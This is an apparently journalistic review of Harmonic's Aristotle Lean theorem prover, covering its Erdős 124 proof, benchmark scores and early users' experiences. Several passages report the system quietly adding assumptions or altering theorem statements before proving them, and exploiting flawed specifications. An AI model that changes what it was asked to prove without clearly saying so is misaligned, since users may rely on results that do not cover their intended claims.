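Aristotle also exposed errors in four exercises in Terence Tao's Lean textbook by disproving them. Two are described above. The third exercise gave the derivative of (x − 2)/(x − 1) as 1/(x − 1)² at every point. A human reader would exclude x = 1, where both expressions divide by zero, but Lean defines division by zero to give zero. The exercise therefore implied that the function has slope 0 there, which is false. The fourth stated that the least upper bound of a bounded set always lies in the set or arbitrarily close to it. This fails for the empty set, which has no members for the bound to be close to.

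Three of the four errors involved cases like these, which a human reader would probably have excluded without comment. Aristotle proved all the other exercises it received and found an unnecessary assumption in two of them. The textbook defines its own integers and sets instead of using Mathlib's, so the system could not just look up the answers.

### Erdős problem 124

Olympiad problems and textbook exercises have known answers, but in late November 2025 Harmonic announced a proof of Erdős problem 124, which a website listed as open. The problem is about writing numbers as sums of powers. It is one of hundreds of unsolved questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom collects and numbers on the site.

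The numbers whose digits in base 3 are all 0 or 1 include 1, 3, 4, 9 and 10, and each is a sum of distinct powers of 3. Similar lists can be made for base 4 and base 7. The problem is whether every sufficiently large whole number is the sum of one entry from each of the three lists, counting zero as an entry. For example, 100 is 84 + 16 + 0, where 84 is 10010 in base 3 and 16 is 100 in base 4.

The general version allows any finite set of different bases d₁, d₂, …, dᵣ, all at least 3, that satisfy

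1/(d₁ − 1) + 1/(d₂ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1

Bases 3, 4 and 7 just meet the condition, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The condition is necessary because a finite set of bases below this threshold cannot work, as Carl Pomerance observed, according to Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, part of a collection of open problems stated in Lean. The open question was whether the condition is also sufficient.

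#### The easy version

The answer depends on whether the number 1 counts as a power. It is the zeroth power of every base, so if it counts, bases 3, 4 and 7 each supply a 1. When Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li asked the question in 1996, they excluded the 1s by allowing only powers from some later point onwards, and they required that the bases have no common factor. Erdős left out the restriction on the powers in two later papers, which the website's version followed.

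With the 1s included, the answer follows from a known result, Brown's criterion. It applies to a list of positive whole numbers in increasing order, with repeats allowed. If the list starts with 1, and each later term is at most one more than the sum of the terms before it, then every whole number up to the list's total is a sum of terms from the list (Geneson, 2026, *Deletion thresholds and exponential examples for complete sequences*).

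The proof takes a few lines. Suppose sums of the terms so far include every number from 0 to S, and the next term is c. Adding c to each of those sums gives every number from c to S + c. If c is at most S + 1, there is no gap between the two ranges, so the sums now include every number from 0 to S + c.

Here is the check for bases 3, 4 and 7, with all their powers in a single list:

| Next power | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 16 | 27 | 49 | 64 | 81 | 243 |
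|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of earlier powers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 17 | 26 | 42 | 69 | 118 | 182 | 263 |
| Largest value allowed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 18 | 27 | 43 | 70 | 119 | 183 | 264 |

Every power is within its limit. To see that this continues forever, let x be the next power in the list. For each base d, the powers of d already in the list add up to (D − 1)/(d − 1), where D is the next unused power of d. Since x is the smallest unused power of any base, D is at least x, so these powers add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1).

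Adding this up over all the bases gives x − 1 multiplied by the sum in the problem's condition. That sum is at least 1, so the earlier powers add up to at least x − 1, as Brown's criterion requires. At x = 243, the earlier powers of the three bases add up to 121, 85 and 57, or 263 in total. The argument works for any bases that meet the condition, and it covers every whole number, not only the large ones.

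Without the 1s, this proof fails at the start. The list for bases 3, 4 and 7 now begins 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, and no sum of its terms equals 1, 2, 5, 6 or 8. The question is then whether such gaps eventually stop, which Brown's criterion doesn't settle. The common-factor condition also matters here, because if every base were a multiple of 3, every sum would be too, and the gaps would never end.

#### The announcement and the corrections

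Tenev announced the proof on X, writing that mathematical superintelligence was "getting closer by the minute". Mindplex quotes Boris Alexeev, the Harmonic mathematician who ran Aristotle on the problem, as believing that the Lean version was "a faithful formalization of (a strengthening of) the conjecture stated on this page".

The news reached the Lean forum on 30 November. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked whether the result was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard, who leads the community's project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, replied that someone who knew the Erdős problems should confirm that the statement was correct before everyone got excited.

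Aristotle's solution answered the question as stated on the website, but not the 1996 one. Tao explained that a missing hypothesis had made the problem a consequence of Brown's criterion. He added that no one had noticed this until Alexeev tried Aristotle, which found and formalized a solution within hours. Alexeev agreed that the system had solved "a" version of the problem but not "the" version. Bloom called the solution nice but very simple in hindsight. He also cautioned against describing such problems as open for 30 years, since many Erdős problems had been forgotten and nobody had seriously tried to solve them.

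In May 2026 Google DeepMind's collection listed the two versions separately. It credited the version with the 1s to Alexeev "using Aristotle" and still listed the 1996 version as a conjecture. Melfi, in *On certain positive integer sequences*, had earlier found a counterexample to a related conjecture by the same four mathematicians and proposed an amended version.

The case shows that a formal statement can be faithful to its source and still miss the intended question. Alexeev's Lean code matched the website, but the website had left out a condition. Finding the omission required knowledge of the 1996 paper, because neither Lean's kernel nor a careful comparison with the website could have revealed it.

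Harmonic can fairly claim that Aristotle, without human help, found a proof that nobody had published. But the proof is short enough for a competition, so it is weak evidence that the system could solve problems that experts had worked hard on.

Erdős problem 728 provided a stronger case in January 2026. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes it as the first Erdős problem that people regarded as fully resolved by AI on its own, though the AI was a combination of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle. Tao noted that this problem's original wording was also flawed, because it allowed unwanted trivial solutions, and that methods from an earlier Pomerance paper also solve it.

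### Programs and their specifications

On 3 December 2025 Harmonic announced a result on VERINA, a benchmark that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and Meta built to test whether AI can write programs and prove them correct. Harmonic used the proving part. Each entry gives a program, a precondition on its input and a postcondition on its output. The goal is to prove that every input that meets the precondition produces an output that meets the postcondition.

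One of the programs finds the length of the longest increasing subsequence in a list of whole numbers. For the list 3, 1, 2 the answer is 2, because 1, 2 is increasing and the full list is not. The postcondition requires that the answer be the length of some increasing subsequence and that no increasing subsequence be longer. Aristotle proved that the program always meets this postcondition.

According to Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code*, the system proved 160 of the 189 statements and disproved 23. Harmonic counts both as solved, which gives 183 out of 189, or 96.8%.

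Counting disproofs is reasonable, because a false statement has no proof and a counterexample is the best possible answer. A system that could only prove statements could have solved at most 166 of them, or 88%. But the 96.8% is not comparable to a score that counts only proofs, and by that measure Aristotle scored 85%. Harmonic says Aristotle far outperformed the leading language models in VERINA's original tests, but those were the models available when the benchmark was new.

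A programmer can also learn from a disproof that something needs fixing, though not necessarily what. One program in the benchmark returns the k most frequent numbers in a list, and its postcondition requires that in a tie, the number that appears earlier in the list comes first. Aristotle's counterexample was the list 4, 1, 2, 1, 4 with k = 2. Both 4 and 1 appear twice, so 4 should come first. The program's output failed the postcondition, presumably because it put 1 before 4.

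Harmonic writes in one part of its post that the algorithm "has a bug" and in another that the postcondition's ordering rule fails to capture the intended meaning. Either could be at fault, since someone who only wants the two most frequent numbers may not care about ties. Lean can prove that the program doesn't meet the specification, but a person has to decide which to change.

Aristotle finished the counterexample with `native_decide`, a tactic that compiles a calculation, runs it and accepts the answer, so the user has to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. Harmonic's Lawrence Wu said that users often asked for a stricter tactic instead.

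### What early users found

Harmonic opened Aristotle's programming interface to selected users in October 2025 and dropped the waiting list in January 2026. Kudryashov (2025), a Harmonic employee and Mathlib maintainer, introduced the interface on the Lean forum in *Discussion thread for Aristotle API*. He encouraged people to try it on real projects but, as a maintainer, told them to understand and clean up any proof they submitted. He also warned that Aristotle would exploit mistakes in a formal statement, so a very short proof of a hard theorem might mean that the assumptions contradicted one another.

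Many users were impressed. Aristotle gave Junyan Xu several missing proofs in about 20 minutes. Chen Ling submitted a faulty statement related to Schur numbers, which concern splitting the whole numbers into groups. Aristotle explained the fault, corrected the statement and proved it in more than 450 lines. But Ling had "no idea about the proof", because it was full of automated tactics that hide many of their steps. Ryan Smith found the system "hit or miss", because it closed some difficult gaps but failed on other proofs that needed only a couple of lines.

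Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, tested Aristotle on a whole textbook about finite groups. Anthropic's Claude extracted the theorems, Aristotle formalized them one at a time, and Claude reviewed the results. About halfway through the first chapter, which covers standard background, Aristotle had formalized everything except part of one theorem. Morrison's only regret was that the proofs were "merely true".

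#### Changed statements

Siddhartha Gadgil had a more troubling experience in November while seeking a version of the Newton–Kantorovich theorem, which gives conditions under which a function must have a zero near a given point. ChatGPT wrote an informal proof, and after a day and a half Aristotle returned a Lean version that compiled. Gadgil then asked ChatGPT whether the Lean theorem covered the intended result. It did not, because Aristotle had added an assumption that a certain linear map has a left inverse.

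For example, a map that flattens three-dimensional space onto a plane has a right inverse but no left inverse. Lifting a point of the plane back into space and then flattening it returns the same point, but flattening a point in space loses its height, which no map can recover. Gadgil had assumed only a right inverse. If both inverses are required, the theorem applies only when the two spaces have the same dimension, which Gadgil called "a serious restriction".

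Harmonic's Alex Best replied that the error was in ChatGPT's proof, which had confused left and right inverses. The argument was valid only with the extra assumption, which Aristotle had correctly made explicit. Best thought this showed the power of formalization, but promised that Harmonic would try to include explanations of such additions in the output.

Best's explanation is convincing, and the theorem Lean checked was true. But a user who had not compared the statements would have relied on a theorem that did not cover the intended cases. A later run removed the assumption, after a few crashes and a file containing only imports. The new theorem still established only that Newton's method converges, so Gadgil planned to add a further goal of proving that it converges to a zero.

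The same issue affects a more favorable result. *From 2.8% to 100%*, a write-up dated 12 January 2026, describes a project that used the language model DeepSeek V3.2 to translate into Lean 318 problems from George Pólya and Gábor Szegő's classic collection on mathematical analysis. The project sent 80 of these to Aristotle, which returned a complete proof for every one. In an earlier test, leading language models had produced complete Lean proofs for only 2.8%.

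Aristotle often had to repair a problem's statement before proving it. Problem 112 is to prove that, for a complex number a and a real number φ, the real part of ā × e^(iφ) equals |a| × cos(φ − arg a). DeepSeek had written the conjugate ā as `conj a` and the absolute value as `Complex.abs a`, but those names were wrong for the current Mathlib. Aristotle replaced them with `star a` and `‖a‖` without changing the meaning. Its proof is three lines long, while its proof for another problem, on velocity and acceleration in polar coordinates, is 110 lines long.

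The write-up calls this a "100% success rate", but the figure covers only a quarter of the translated problems, and the other 238 were still pending. It also doesn't report an independent check that all 80 final statements match the book. If the prover could change the statements as well as prove them, some of the 80 theorems it proved may differ from the problems in the book.

#### Unfinished files

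Complaints increased when the waiting list ended. In *Aristotle's waitlist is gone* (Sharpe, 2026), Timothy Chow reported submitting a conjecture with a single `sorry` and asking for the simplest case. The returned file had no `sorry`, but the theorem statement and some definitions were also missing, apparently because Aristotle had deleted them. Chow tried again four days later and it worked. His best guess was that the first attempt had used the wrong version of the file, so this is poor evidence that Aristotle deletes statements it can't prove.

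Other users reported that Aristotle had failed to return a complete proof. Kelly Davis waited a few hours and got the original theorem back with its `sorry` still in place. Another user received a note saying that the request had reached its budget and that the partial file should be resubmitted. Kudryashov explained that the system had detected its failure, and suggested adding more guidance before trying again. A message that Aristotle "took a wrong turn" indicated an internal error, which the developers were working to fix.

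Some users saw connection errors after hours of waiting. Harmonic's Vikram Shanker apologized and blamed network instability as usage grew. The runs had often continued on Harmonic's servers, and users could download the results from their history. Malcolm Sharpe, who started the thread, criticized the style of Aristotle's proof that a formula for entropy is continuous, which used five lines where two commands were enough. Achim, who had asked what to improve, agreed that the shorter proof looked much better.

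The budget was probably the most serious limitation for long projects. Paul Chavez uploaded a paper on algebra and, after several hours, received 822 lines that formalized its key parts but not the whole paper. When Chavez resubmitted the paper with the partial result attached, Aristotle ignored that result and started again.

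## The launch of Aristotle Agent in March 2026

Harmonic released Aristotle Agent on Tuesday 17 March 2026, about two months after it dropped the waiting list for the previous version. According to *Robinhood CEO Vlad Tenev touts autonomous mathematician as Harmonic unveils Aristotle Agent*, the company and Tenev made these claims:

- Aristotle Agent is the "world's first autonomous mathematician".
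- It reads problems in plain English and turns them into formal proofs.
- It can work for up to 24 hours without assistance.
- It ranks first in formal mathematics on ProofBench, Vals AI's benchmark of graduate-level theorems, 15% ahead of its closest competitor.
- It writes "repo-quality" code, which some users had already merged into their projects unmodified.
- It is free, "for now".

### The claims and the evidence

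The claim that the agent is an "autonomous mathematician" is hard to test because mathematicians do more than prove theorems. They also choose questions, invent definitions and judge which results matter. Harmonic's other claims all involve a problem or project that a user supplies, so they fit a narrower meaning, in which the system is given a research problem and returns a proof without further help. Even to support that, Harmonic would need to cite research problems the agent had solved alone, and the news article mentions none. Whether the agent was the first also depends on what other systems had done by then.

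The 24 hours are a limit on running time, and a job can use all of it and still fail. In January, Tom de Groot described two failed jobs in Kudryashov's forum thread about the programming interface. He had submitted both for a project on the prime number theorem. One came back marked "Failed" after 24 hours. The other reached 96% after 17 hours, stayed there for at least six more and then failed too. Neither returned a file or an explanation. Long unattended jobs were not new in March, since Siddhartha Gadgil's run in November had taken a day and a half. The useful improvement would be in what the user has when a job ends. The newer version did better on this in the LeanMarathon test described earlier, where it returned an unfinished file with a report on the gaps.

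The 15% lead on ProofBench could mean 15 percentage points or a score 15% higher than the next system's. If the next system had solved 40% of the problems, Aristotle would have solved 55% on the first reading and 46% on the second. Eco's *What Is the Harmonic Aristotle API?*, a guide for blockchain developers from the same month, attributes a lead of 15 percentage points to Harmonic. This is the more natural reading, since benchmark scores are already percentages, but Eco doesn't give either system's score.

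#### "Repo-quality" code

A repository, or repo, is the shared store of a project's files, and merging a contribution adds it to the project. Code can pass Lean's kernel and still be unfit to merge because it is hard to read or could stop working when Mathlib changes.

Aristotle's use of the tactic `aesop` shows the difference. This tactic tries many standard steps automatically. If it can't finish the proof, the next tactic continues from wherever it stopped. An update to Mathlib may change where `aesop` stops and break every line after it, so careful authors use it only to finish a goal. Aristotle often used it in the middle of a proof. In Junyan Xu's example, `aesop` only introduced and named variables, which a much simpler tactic could have done.

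Lean users complained about this and other habits throughout the autumn. Kim Morrison asked for fewer semicolons, shorter notation and comments that wrap automatically, and shared a script that cleaned up common defects. On 20 December Harmonic announced that Aristotle would no longer use `aesop` in the middle of proofs. Nick Adfor then pointed out that it still used `induction'` and `refine'`, two older tactics that Mathlib discourages. Other users replied that these were easy to fix by hand.

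Harmonic had therefore dealt with one of the main complaints by the launch, and it's plausible that some users could merge the code unchanged. But the news article doesn't identify these users or their projects. Standards for merging code also vary a lot between projects, because the owner of a personal repository can merge anything, while a contribution to Mathlib has to satisfy reviewers. Harmonic later made a stronger claim on its product page, that leaders of large formalization projects are "increasingly" accepting Aristotle's code without modifications, but it gives no names or numbers there either.

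#### Free, with conditions

The claim about price is the easiest to confirm, since anyone could sign up and try the system. Tenev said "for now," so Harmonic could still charge later. A user had asked about a paid version in October 2025, and Kudryashov replied that a confidentiality agreement prevented any estimate of when it would come.

Aristotle came with other conditions. Kudryashov confirmed that Harmonic stored every query, which matters to anyone with an unpublished result. The original terms also barred users from developing any "competing or substantially similar product", apparently forever and even without using Aristotle. Eric Wieser, a Lean user, objected that this probably ruled out people who produced Lean data under contract. Harmonic's Vikram Shanker said the company only wanted to stop people from training on Aristotle's output or using it to build a rival, and nine days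 later he announced revised terms.

Eco describes a $1 million Harmonic grant program for researchers who lead ambitious formalization projects and for students and developers.

### What changed for users

In 2024, well before the agent, Harmonic announced an interface that took a problem in plain English, formalized it, solved it and answered in both English and Lean. A test version of an iPhone app followed in July 2025. It showed solutions with their Lean code, according to The Decoder's *AI startup tackles bottleneck where people spend more time checking AI content*.

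The programming interface that opened to selected users in October 2025 worked only with Lean. A user submitted one file, and the tool uploaded the other project files it depended on. Aristotle then tried to fill each `sorry` in the submitted file. Harmonic's servers ran Lean 4.20, so code written for a newer version could fail before any proving began. The company moved to Lean 4.24 on 26 November, as Shanker announced in *Aristotle SDK bug reports*, a thread started by Adfor (2025).

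This interface began accepting English in November, with some early problems. The tool rejected any file whose name didn't end in `.lean`, even if the file was meant to contain English. Kelly Davis got around this by saving the sentence "Prove that the sum of two even numbers is even" as a `.lean` file. In the tutorial *Part 7. Aristotle prover*, the user cryptodogares instead pastes in a geometry problem about a trapezoid. A demonstration job in the web version waited in a queue and then ran for about 20 minutes.

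Users still had to organize the work themselves. If a theorem contained 16 placeholders, Aristotle returned no proofs for it unless it could fill all 16, so Alex Meiburg recommended turning each placeholder into its own small theorem. Aristotle also rejected files if users had added their own axioms, so de Groot had to restate five unproved results from another part of the project. That November, Kudryashov described Aristotle as a "black box" that took in a file or a problem and returned proofs.

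Just before the launch, a large formalization could still require a lot of human organizing. In Ilin's project, which ran from 1 to 10 March 2026, AI agents produced 10,445 lines of Lean over more than 27,200 turns, at a cost of about $6,300. Ilin, who called the method "semi-autonomous", wrote 229 prompts, set the overall strategy and checked the definitions.

The agent took over part of this coordination. It accepts a whole project with an instruction in English, and it can edit the project's files as well as fill gaps in them. In early January, users were still running the command `prove-from-file`, which took a single file. By March, Eco was quoting `submit`, which takes a project folder, and `formalize`, which takes a mathematics paper. Paul Chavez had already uploaded a paper to the previous version.

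### From request to returned files

People can use Aristotle through a website, a command-line tool or their own programs. The website is the simplest, because a user can sign in and type a problem. API Evangelist's *Harmonic*, an independent profile from October 2026, says programs can send the same kinds of request over the internet with an access key. Harmonic had no official connector for other AI agents at that point, but a user had built one.

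The session below uses the command-line tool, following Harmonic's guide to version 2.0.0. The theorem and the possible results are invented. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove that the average of two consecutive primes is never prime. The proof takes one line on paper, because the average lies between the two primes and no other prime does.

**Writing the statement.** The user could describe the theorem in English, but here writes it in Lean and saves it in an existing project:

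```
theorem average_not_prime (p q : ℕ)
    (hp : p.Prime) (hq : q.Prime) (hpq : p < q)
    (hgap : ∀ r, p < r → r < q → ¬ r.Prime) :
    ¬ ((p + q) / 2).Prime := by
  sorry
```

The assumptions are that p and q are prime, that p is smaller than q, and that no number between them is prime. The last line before the `sorry` states that their average is not prime.

The Lean version of the theorem needs careful reading before anyone submits it, because it is false although the English version is true. Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so it computes the average of the primes 2 and 3 as 2, which is prime, instead of 2.5. Noticing this early can save hours. Until at least January, users had trouble stopping a run, and when one asked about it in October, Shanker advised correcting the file and starting another run alongside the first.

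**Sending the project.** The user creates an access key on Harmonic's website, saves it on the computer and runs:

```
aristotle submit "Prove average_not_prime" --project-dir ./primes --wait
```

The work happens on Harmonic's servers. The `--wait` option keeps the command open until the attempt ends, but users can omit it and switch off their computers. Adfor left a computer running for several nights before learning this.

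**Collecting the result.** Two more commands list recent projects and download the files of one of them:

```
aristotle list --limit 10
aristotle download <project-id> --destination result.tar.gz
```

**Reading what came back.** Aristotle could respond to the faulty statement in several ways. It might return 2 and 3 as a counterexample. It might add the assumption that p is greater than 2. Both primes are then odd, so their average is a whole number strictly between them, and `hgap` finishes the proof. Or it might avoid division by rewriting the conclusion to say that p + q is never twice a prime:

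```
∀ r, r.Prime → p + q ≠ 2 * r
```

This covers every case, including 2 and 3, because 5 is odd. Lean would accept a proof of either repaired version, but only the rewritten conclusion fully matches the original theorem, so someone has to check which version Aristotle returned. In January, for example, Yoh Tanimoto submitted a false statement to see whether Aristotle would find a counterexample, but it added an assumption instead.

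The user also has to look for any remaining `sorry`, run `#print axioms` and make sure the files compile with the project's own versions of Lean and Mathlib. The user must also compare all the edited files with the originals, a check that matters more because the agent can edit a whole project. For example, if the project has its own definition of "consecutive primes" in another file, changing that definition changes what the theorem means, even if its statement stays the same. This comparison can mean more reading than the older version required.

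Merging code into a personal project needs only the owner's approval. Merging into Mathlib requires review, and Kudryashov had warned contributors that the reviewers "will talk to you, not Aristotle". Kudryashov also asked contributors to credit Aristotle as a co-author if it had written a substantial part of the code.

For a whole paper, the command is:

```
aristotle formalize paper.tex --wait --destination output.tar.gz
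```

Here Aristotle writes the definitions and theorem statements as well as the proofs, so the user has to check them all against the paper. If some proofs are missing, the user must also decide whether to add guidance and resubmit, write the missing steps by hand, or give up on those proofs.

### Early coverage

The first reports mostly repeated Harmonic's description. Two days after the launch, aiwereld.nl called the agent "free" and "autonomous" in its Dutch headline, *Harmonic lanceert gratis autonome wiskunde AI Aristotle Agent lost complexe problemen op* (2026). Neither the news article on Tenev's post nor Eco's guide quotes a mathematician or Lean user who had tried the new version.

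Eco's guide also went beyond the evidence with its claim that Aristotle returns no result if a proof fails. In November, Adfor had received a file with two lemmas unproved, each under a comment that Aristotle had "failed to find a proof". A developer who relied on Eco's description could mistake a returned file for a finished proof.

Eco also wrote that developers can submit their code for checking without being experts in formal methods, but someone still has to judge whether the Lean theorem describes what the software should do. For example, a payment program proven never to create money could still send money to the wrong person. Eco's readers build systems that move money, so they have good reason to read the theorem closely, but many of them are probably new to Lean.

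## Benchmark results from March to November 2026

On 29 October 2026, Aristotle ranked 14th on ProofBench, the benchmark on which Harmonic had claimed first place at the launch, with 86 of the 100 problems solved. Three of Anthropic's general-purpose Claude models and AlephProver, a specialized system from the company Logical Intelligence, had solved all 100.

### How ProofBench works

The testing company Vals AI created ProofBench with a group of experienced Lean users. *FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes 200 problems from graduate textbooks, lecture notes and doctoral qualifying exams. Of these, 56 are in real analysis and 34 are in probability, and the rest range from linear algebra to algebraic geometry. The formalizers chose problems that could be stated with Mathlib's existing definitions and that would challenge a capable model of late 2025.

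One problem asks for a bounded continuous function f on the positive numbers that tends to 0 so slowly that the integral of |f(x)|ᵖ is infinite for every p > 0. The function 1/(x + 1) is not slow enough, because its square has a finite integral. But 1/log(x + 2) works, since the logarithm grows more slowly than any power of x. For x ≥ 2,

(log(x + 2))ᵖ ≤ (2p)ᵖ × x

So f(x)ᵖ is at least 1/x divided by a constant, and the integral of 1/x from 2 to infinity is infinite. Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) reproduces a model's accepted proof, which uses the same function and bound. The proof takes 66 lines of Lean, many of which establish facts a human reader would accept at once, such as that log 2 is positive.

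ProofBench gives solvers each problem in English and in Lean, so it tests proving but not translation. Six people wrote the Lean statements, and at least one other person reviewed each. Reviewers have to consider differences between the two versions, such as the one in the paper's sample problem. The English version concerns a "non-negative" set function, which assigns a size to each set. The sizes add up for two disjoint sets, and they tend to 0 along any decreasing sequence of sets with nothing in common. The task is to prove that they also add up for any infinite sequence of disjoint sets. The Lean version doesn't require the sizes to be non-negative, so solvers have to prove a slightly more general result than the English version states. The theorem is still true, because the unions of the sets left after the first n form such a decreasing sequence, so their sizes tend to 0.

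General-purpose models work in a harness with three tools. One searches Mathlib, another runs Lean code and returns any errors, and the last submits the proof. A model has up to 40 turns and can submit only once. Lean either accepts or rejects the proof, with no partial credit.

A model that never submits a proof for a ProofBench problem scores zero on it, even if it was close. According to Vals AI, nearly all the proofs DeepSeek V4 submits are correct, but it scores only 16% because it usually runs out of turns before submitting. It does so despite a turn counter, warnings over the last ten turns and a final turn in which it can only submit. Low ProofBench scores are therefore a poor guide to mathematical ability, though failure to submit matters less among the top scorers.

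### From first place to fourteenth

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 proved 33.5% of the 200 problems in Ravi and colleagues' paper, the most of any general-purpose model. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came next with 18.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 took an average of 67 minutes and cost an average of $1.34 per problem.

The paper did not test Aristotle. When Harmonic announced its 15% lead that month, the closest competitor may have been Claude Opus 4.5 or something newer. If that competitor solved about a third of the problems and the lead was 15 percentage points, Aristotle would have solved just under half.

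By late October the leaderboard looked very different. These are some of its rows:

| Place | System | Solved | Cost per problem | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tied) | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | $0.56 | 5 min 48 s |
| 1 (tied) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | $0.96 | 5 min 51 s |
| 1 (tied) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 100% | $2.70 | 7 min 58 s |
| 1 (tied) | AlephProver | 100% | $9.35 | 18 min 28 s |
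| 5 (tied) | GPT-6.1 Sol | 99% | $0.23 | 4 min 45 s |
| 5 (tied) | Gemini 4 Argon | 99% | $0.78 | 6 min 20 s |
| 12 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89% | $0.17 | 6 min 58 s |
| 13 | Kimi K3 | 87% | $1.65 | 34 min 31 s |
| 14 | Aristotle | 86% | not recorded | not recorded |

Vals AI warns that these scores, from version 1.1 of the benchmark, are not comparable with scores from earlier versions. The October board also uses only a private set of 100 problems, while the March paper covered 200. Subtracting a March score from 86% therefore does not show how much Aristotle improved.

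The revisions probably don't explain such a large rise in the general-purpose models' scores. Both versions used Lean 4.25.2 and a limit of 40 turns. One change that Vals AI describes in detail, accepting proofs that use `native_decide`, altered the results of seven models by one problem each.

Aristotle's exact rank means little because a score of 86% on 100 problems has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Another set of similar problems could easily have moved it several places either way. The gap between 86% and 99% or 100% is much less likely to be due to chance. Vals AI does not say which release of Aristotle it tested or when, so Harmonic may have had a stronger version by October.

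#### The problem only Aristotle had solved

Vals AI's notes also say that Aristotle proved one problem that no language model did, but this must have been written before a language model solved all 100 problems.

The problem comes from Robin Hartshorne's textbook on algebraic geometry and concerns hypersurfaces, which are the sets of solutions to a single polynomial equation. If a hypersurface cuts a shape without containing it, every piece of the intersection has one dimension fewer than the shape. For example, over the complex numbers, the sphere x² + y² + z² = 1 and the plane z = 1 intersect where x² + y² = 0, or (x + iy)(x − iy) = 0. This is a pair of lines, so the dimension falls from two to one. With only real numbers, the sphere and plane would touch at a single point, and the dimension would fall to zero.

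Aristotle wrote about 450 lines of supporting theory about dimension before it reached the theorem. AlephProver failed in its first run and succeeded in its second. This one proof cost $113, about twice the cost of running Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the whole benchmark.

The outdated note does record a real achievement. For part of 2026, Aristotle could do something on ProofBench that no general-purpose model could.

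### Unequal conditions

Vals AI tested Aristotle under different conditions from the language models. It sent Aristotle each Lean statement with a `sorry` in place of the proof and instructions like those for the other models. But Aristotle runs in its own harness on Harmonic's servers, so the 40-turn limit did not apply. Because of this difference, Epoch AI, a research organization that also publishes ProofBench results, keeps Aristotle's score in its data but leaves it off its chart.

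There were three other differences:

- **Lean version.** Vals AI checked Aristotle's proofs in Lean 4.28 and a matching version of Mathlib. A newer library can contain extra theorems, but it can also rename old ones, so the effect could go either way.
- **Helper lemmas.** Aristotle returns a whole file, so it can prove separate lemmas before the main theorem. The language models submit only the proof and have to establish any intermediate facts inside it. This is mostly a matter of layout, although separate lemmas make a long argument easier to manage.
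- **Web search.** The language models had no internet access. Aristotle did, because its interface offers no way to turn searching off.

Aristotle solved 86 of the 100 problems. It solved all 40 of the problems on which it did not search the web and 46 of the 60 (77%) on which it did.

Searching didn't necessarily make Aristotle worse, because it probably searched more often on difficult problems, which it was more likely to fail anyway. Nor did it necessarily find 46 answers online. It may have looked up the name of a Mathlib theorem, which the other models could do with their own search tool. But Vals AI withholds the informal proofs from every entrant, and many textbook exercises have solutions on the web, so a search could have given Aristotle an argument that the other models had to find for themselves.

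Vals AI doesn't report which web pages Aristotle read. Without web access, it would presumably have scored between 40% and 86%, and the published figures are not enough to narrow that range. A fair test would rerun the same 60 problems with search disabled, but Harmonic's interface doesn't let users disable it.

Most of these differences favoured Aristotle, so they don't explain why it finished behind 13 other systems. Its limited computing budget might explain part of the gap. Vals AI ran Aristotle once, and earlier users had found that a job could run out of budget and return a partial file for them to resubmit.

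AlephProver solved one more problem when given higher cost and time limits. It ran with web search disabled and in the same version of Lean as the language models. With limits of $75 and 90 minutes per problem, it solved 99 problems. Logical Intelligence said it had intended higher limits and asked for another run with $500 and 24 hours, which produced the 100% on the leaderboard. The only result that changed was for the Hartshorne problem, which AlephProver had also failed in three more attempts that Vals AI ran at the lower limits.

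### Tests beyond ProofBench

By October the best models could solve nearly all of ProofBench's problems, so it could no longer distinguish between them. Other tests from 2026 used harder or more specialized theorems, or tasks that included writing the Lean statement.

#### LoCoBench

*AIProver* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 existing systems on a task much closer to Harmonic's promise of turning English into verified mathematics. Its benchmark, LoCoBench, gives a system a theorem and its proof in ordinary language, and the system has to write the definitions, the theorem statement and a complete proof in Lean.

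The test set has 771 problems. The researchers took 700 from the library of Mizar, an older proof assistant, choosing the theorems with the longest proofs in seven subjects. A language model translated these from Mizar's formal language into English, and another model checked the translation. The other 71 come from a textbook on bounded arithmetic, a branch of logic. None of the theorem and proof pairs had a public Lean version to copy.

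Each system had four attempts at a problem and succeeded if any of them passed. An attempt passed if the Lean file compiled, contained no `sorry` and stated the right theorem. To check the theorem, two language models each compared the Lean version with the Mizar original and compared an English translation of the Lean with the English input. All four verdicts had to be positive.

| System | At least one file compiled | Complete proof of the right theorem |
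|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 93.3% | 14.8% |
| Aristotle | 43.2% | 18.4% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.0% | 34.1% |
| AIProver alone | 94.8% | 36.7% |
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 92.2% | 41.9% |
| AIProver with Claude Code and Opus 5 | 100.0% | 79.8% |

Claude Code and Codex are harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI built for programming. Claude Code scored slightly below Aristotle when it ran Opus 4.7 and far above it when it ran Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol also beat Aristotle, with 25.2%, when it had to write each file in one go without tools.

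Much of Aristotle's deficit comes from files that did not compile. On problems where at least one file compiled, Aristotle produced a correct theorem for 43% and Claude Code with Opus 5 for 45%, so they were about equally faithful. The low compilation rate is surprising for a system that checks its steps in Lean. Some of it may be due to jobs that returned nothing or returned code for a different version of Lean.

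Jana and colleagues designed both the benchmark and AIProver, its highest-scoring system, so an independent group should repeat the AIProver results. But they had no obvious reason to favour Claude Code over Aristotle. The judging is a larger source of uncertainty, because two language models can make the same mistake about what a theorem means.

#### Formal-AVS

Aristotle did much better on a small benchmark from statistics. Suppose a website compares two designs and its owner looks at the results every day, planning to stop once one design seems better. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of error on any single day, so over many days the chance of at least one error is much higher. An anytime-valid confidence sequence avoids this by requiring that

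P(θ lies in Cₙ for every n) ≥ 0.95

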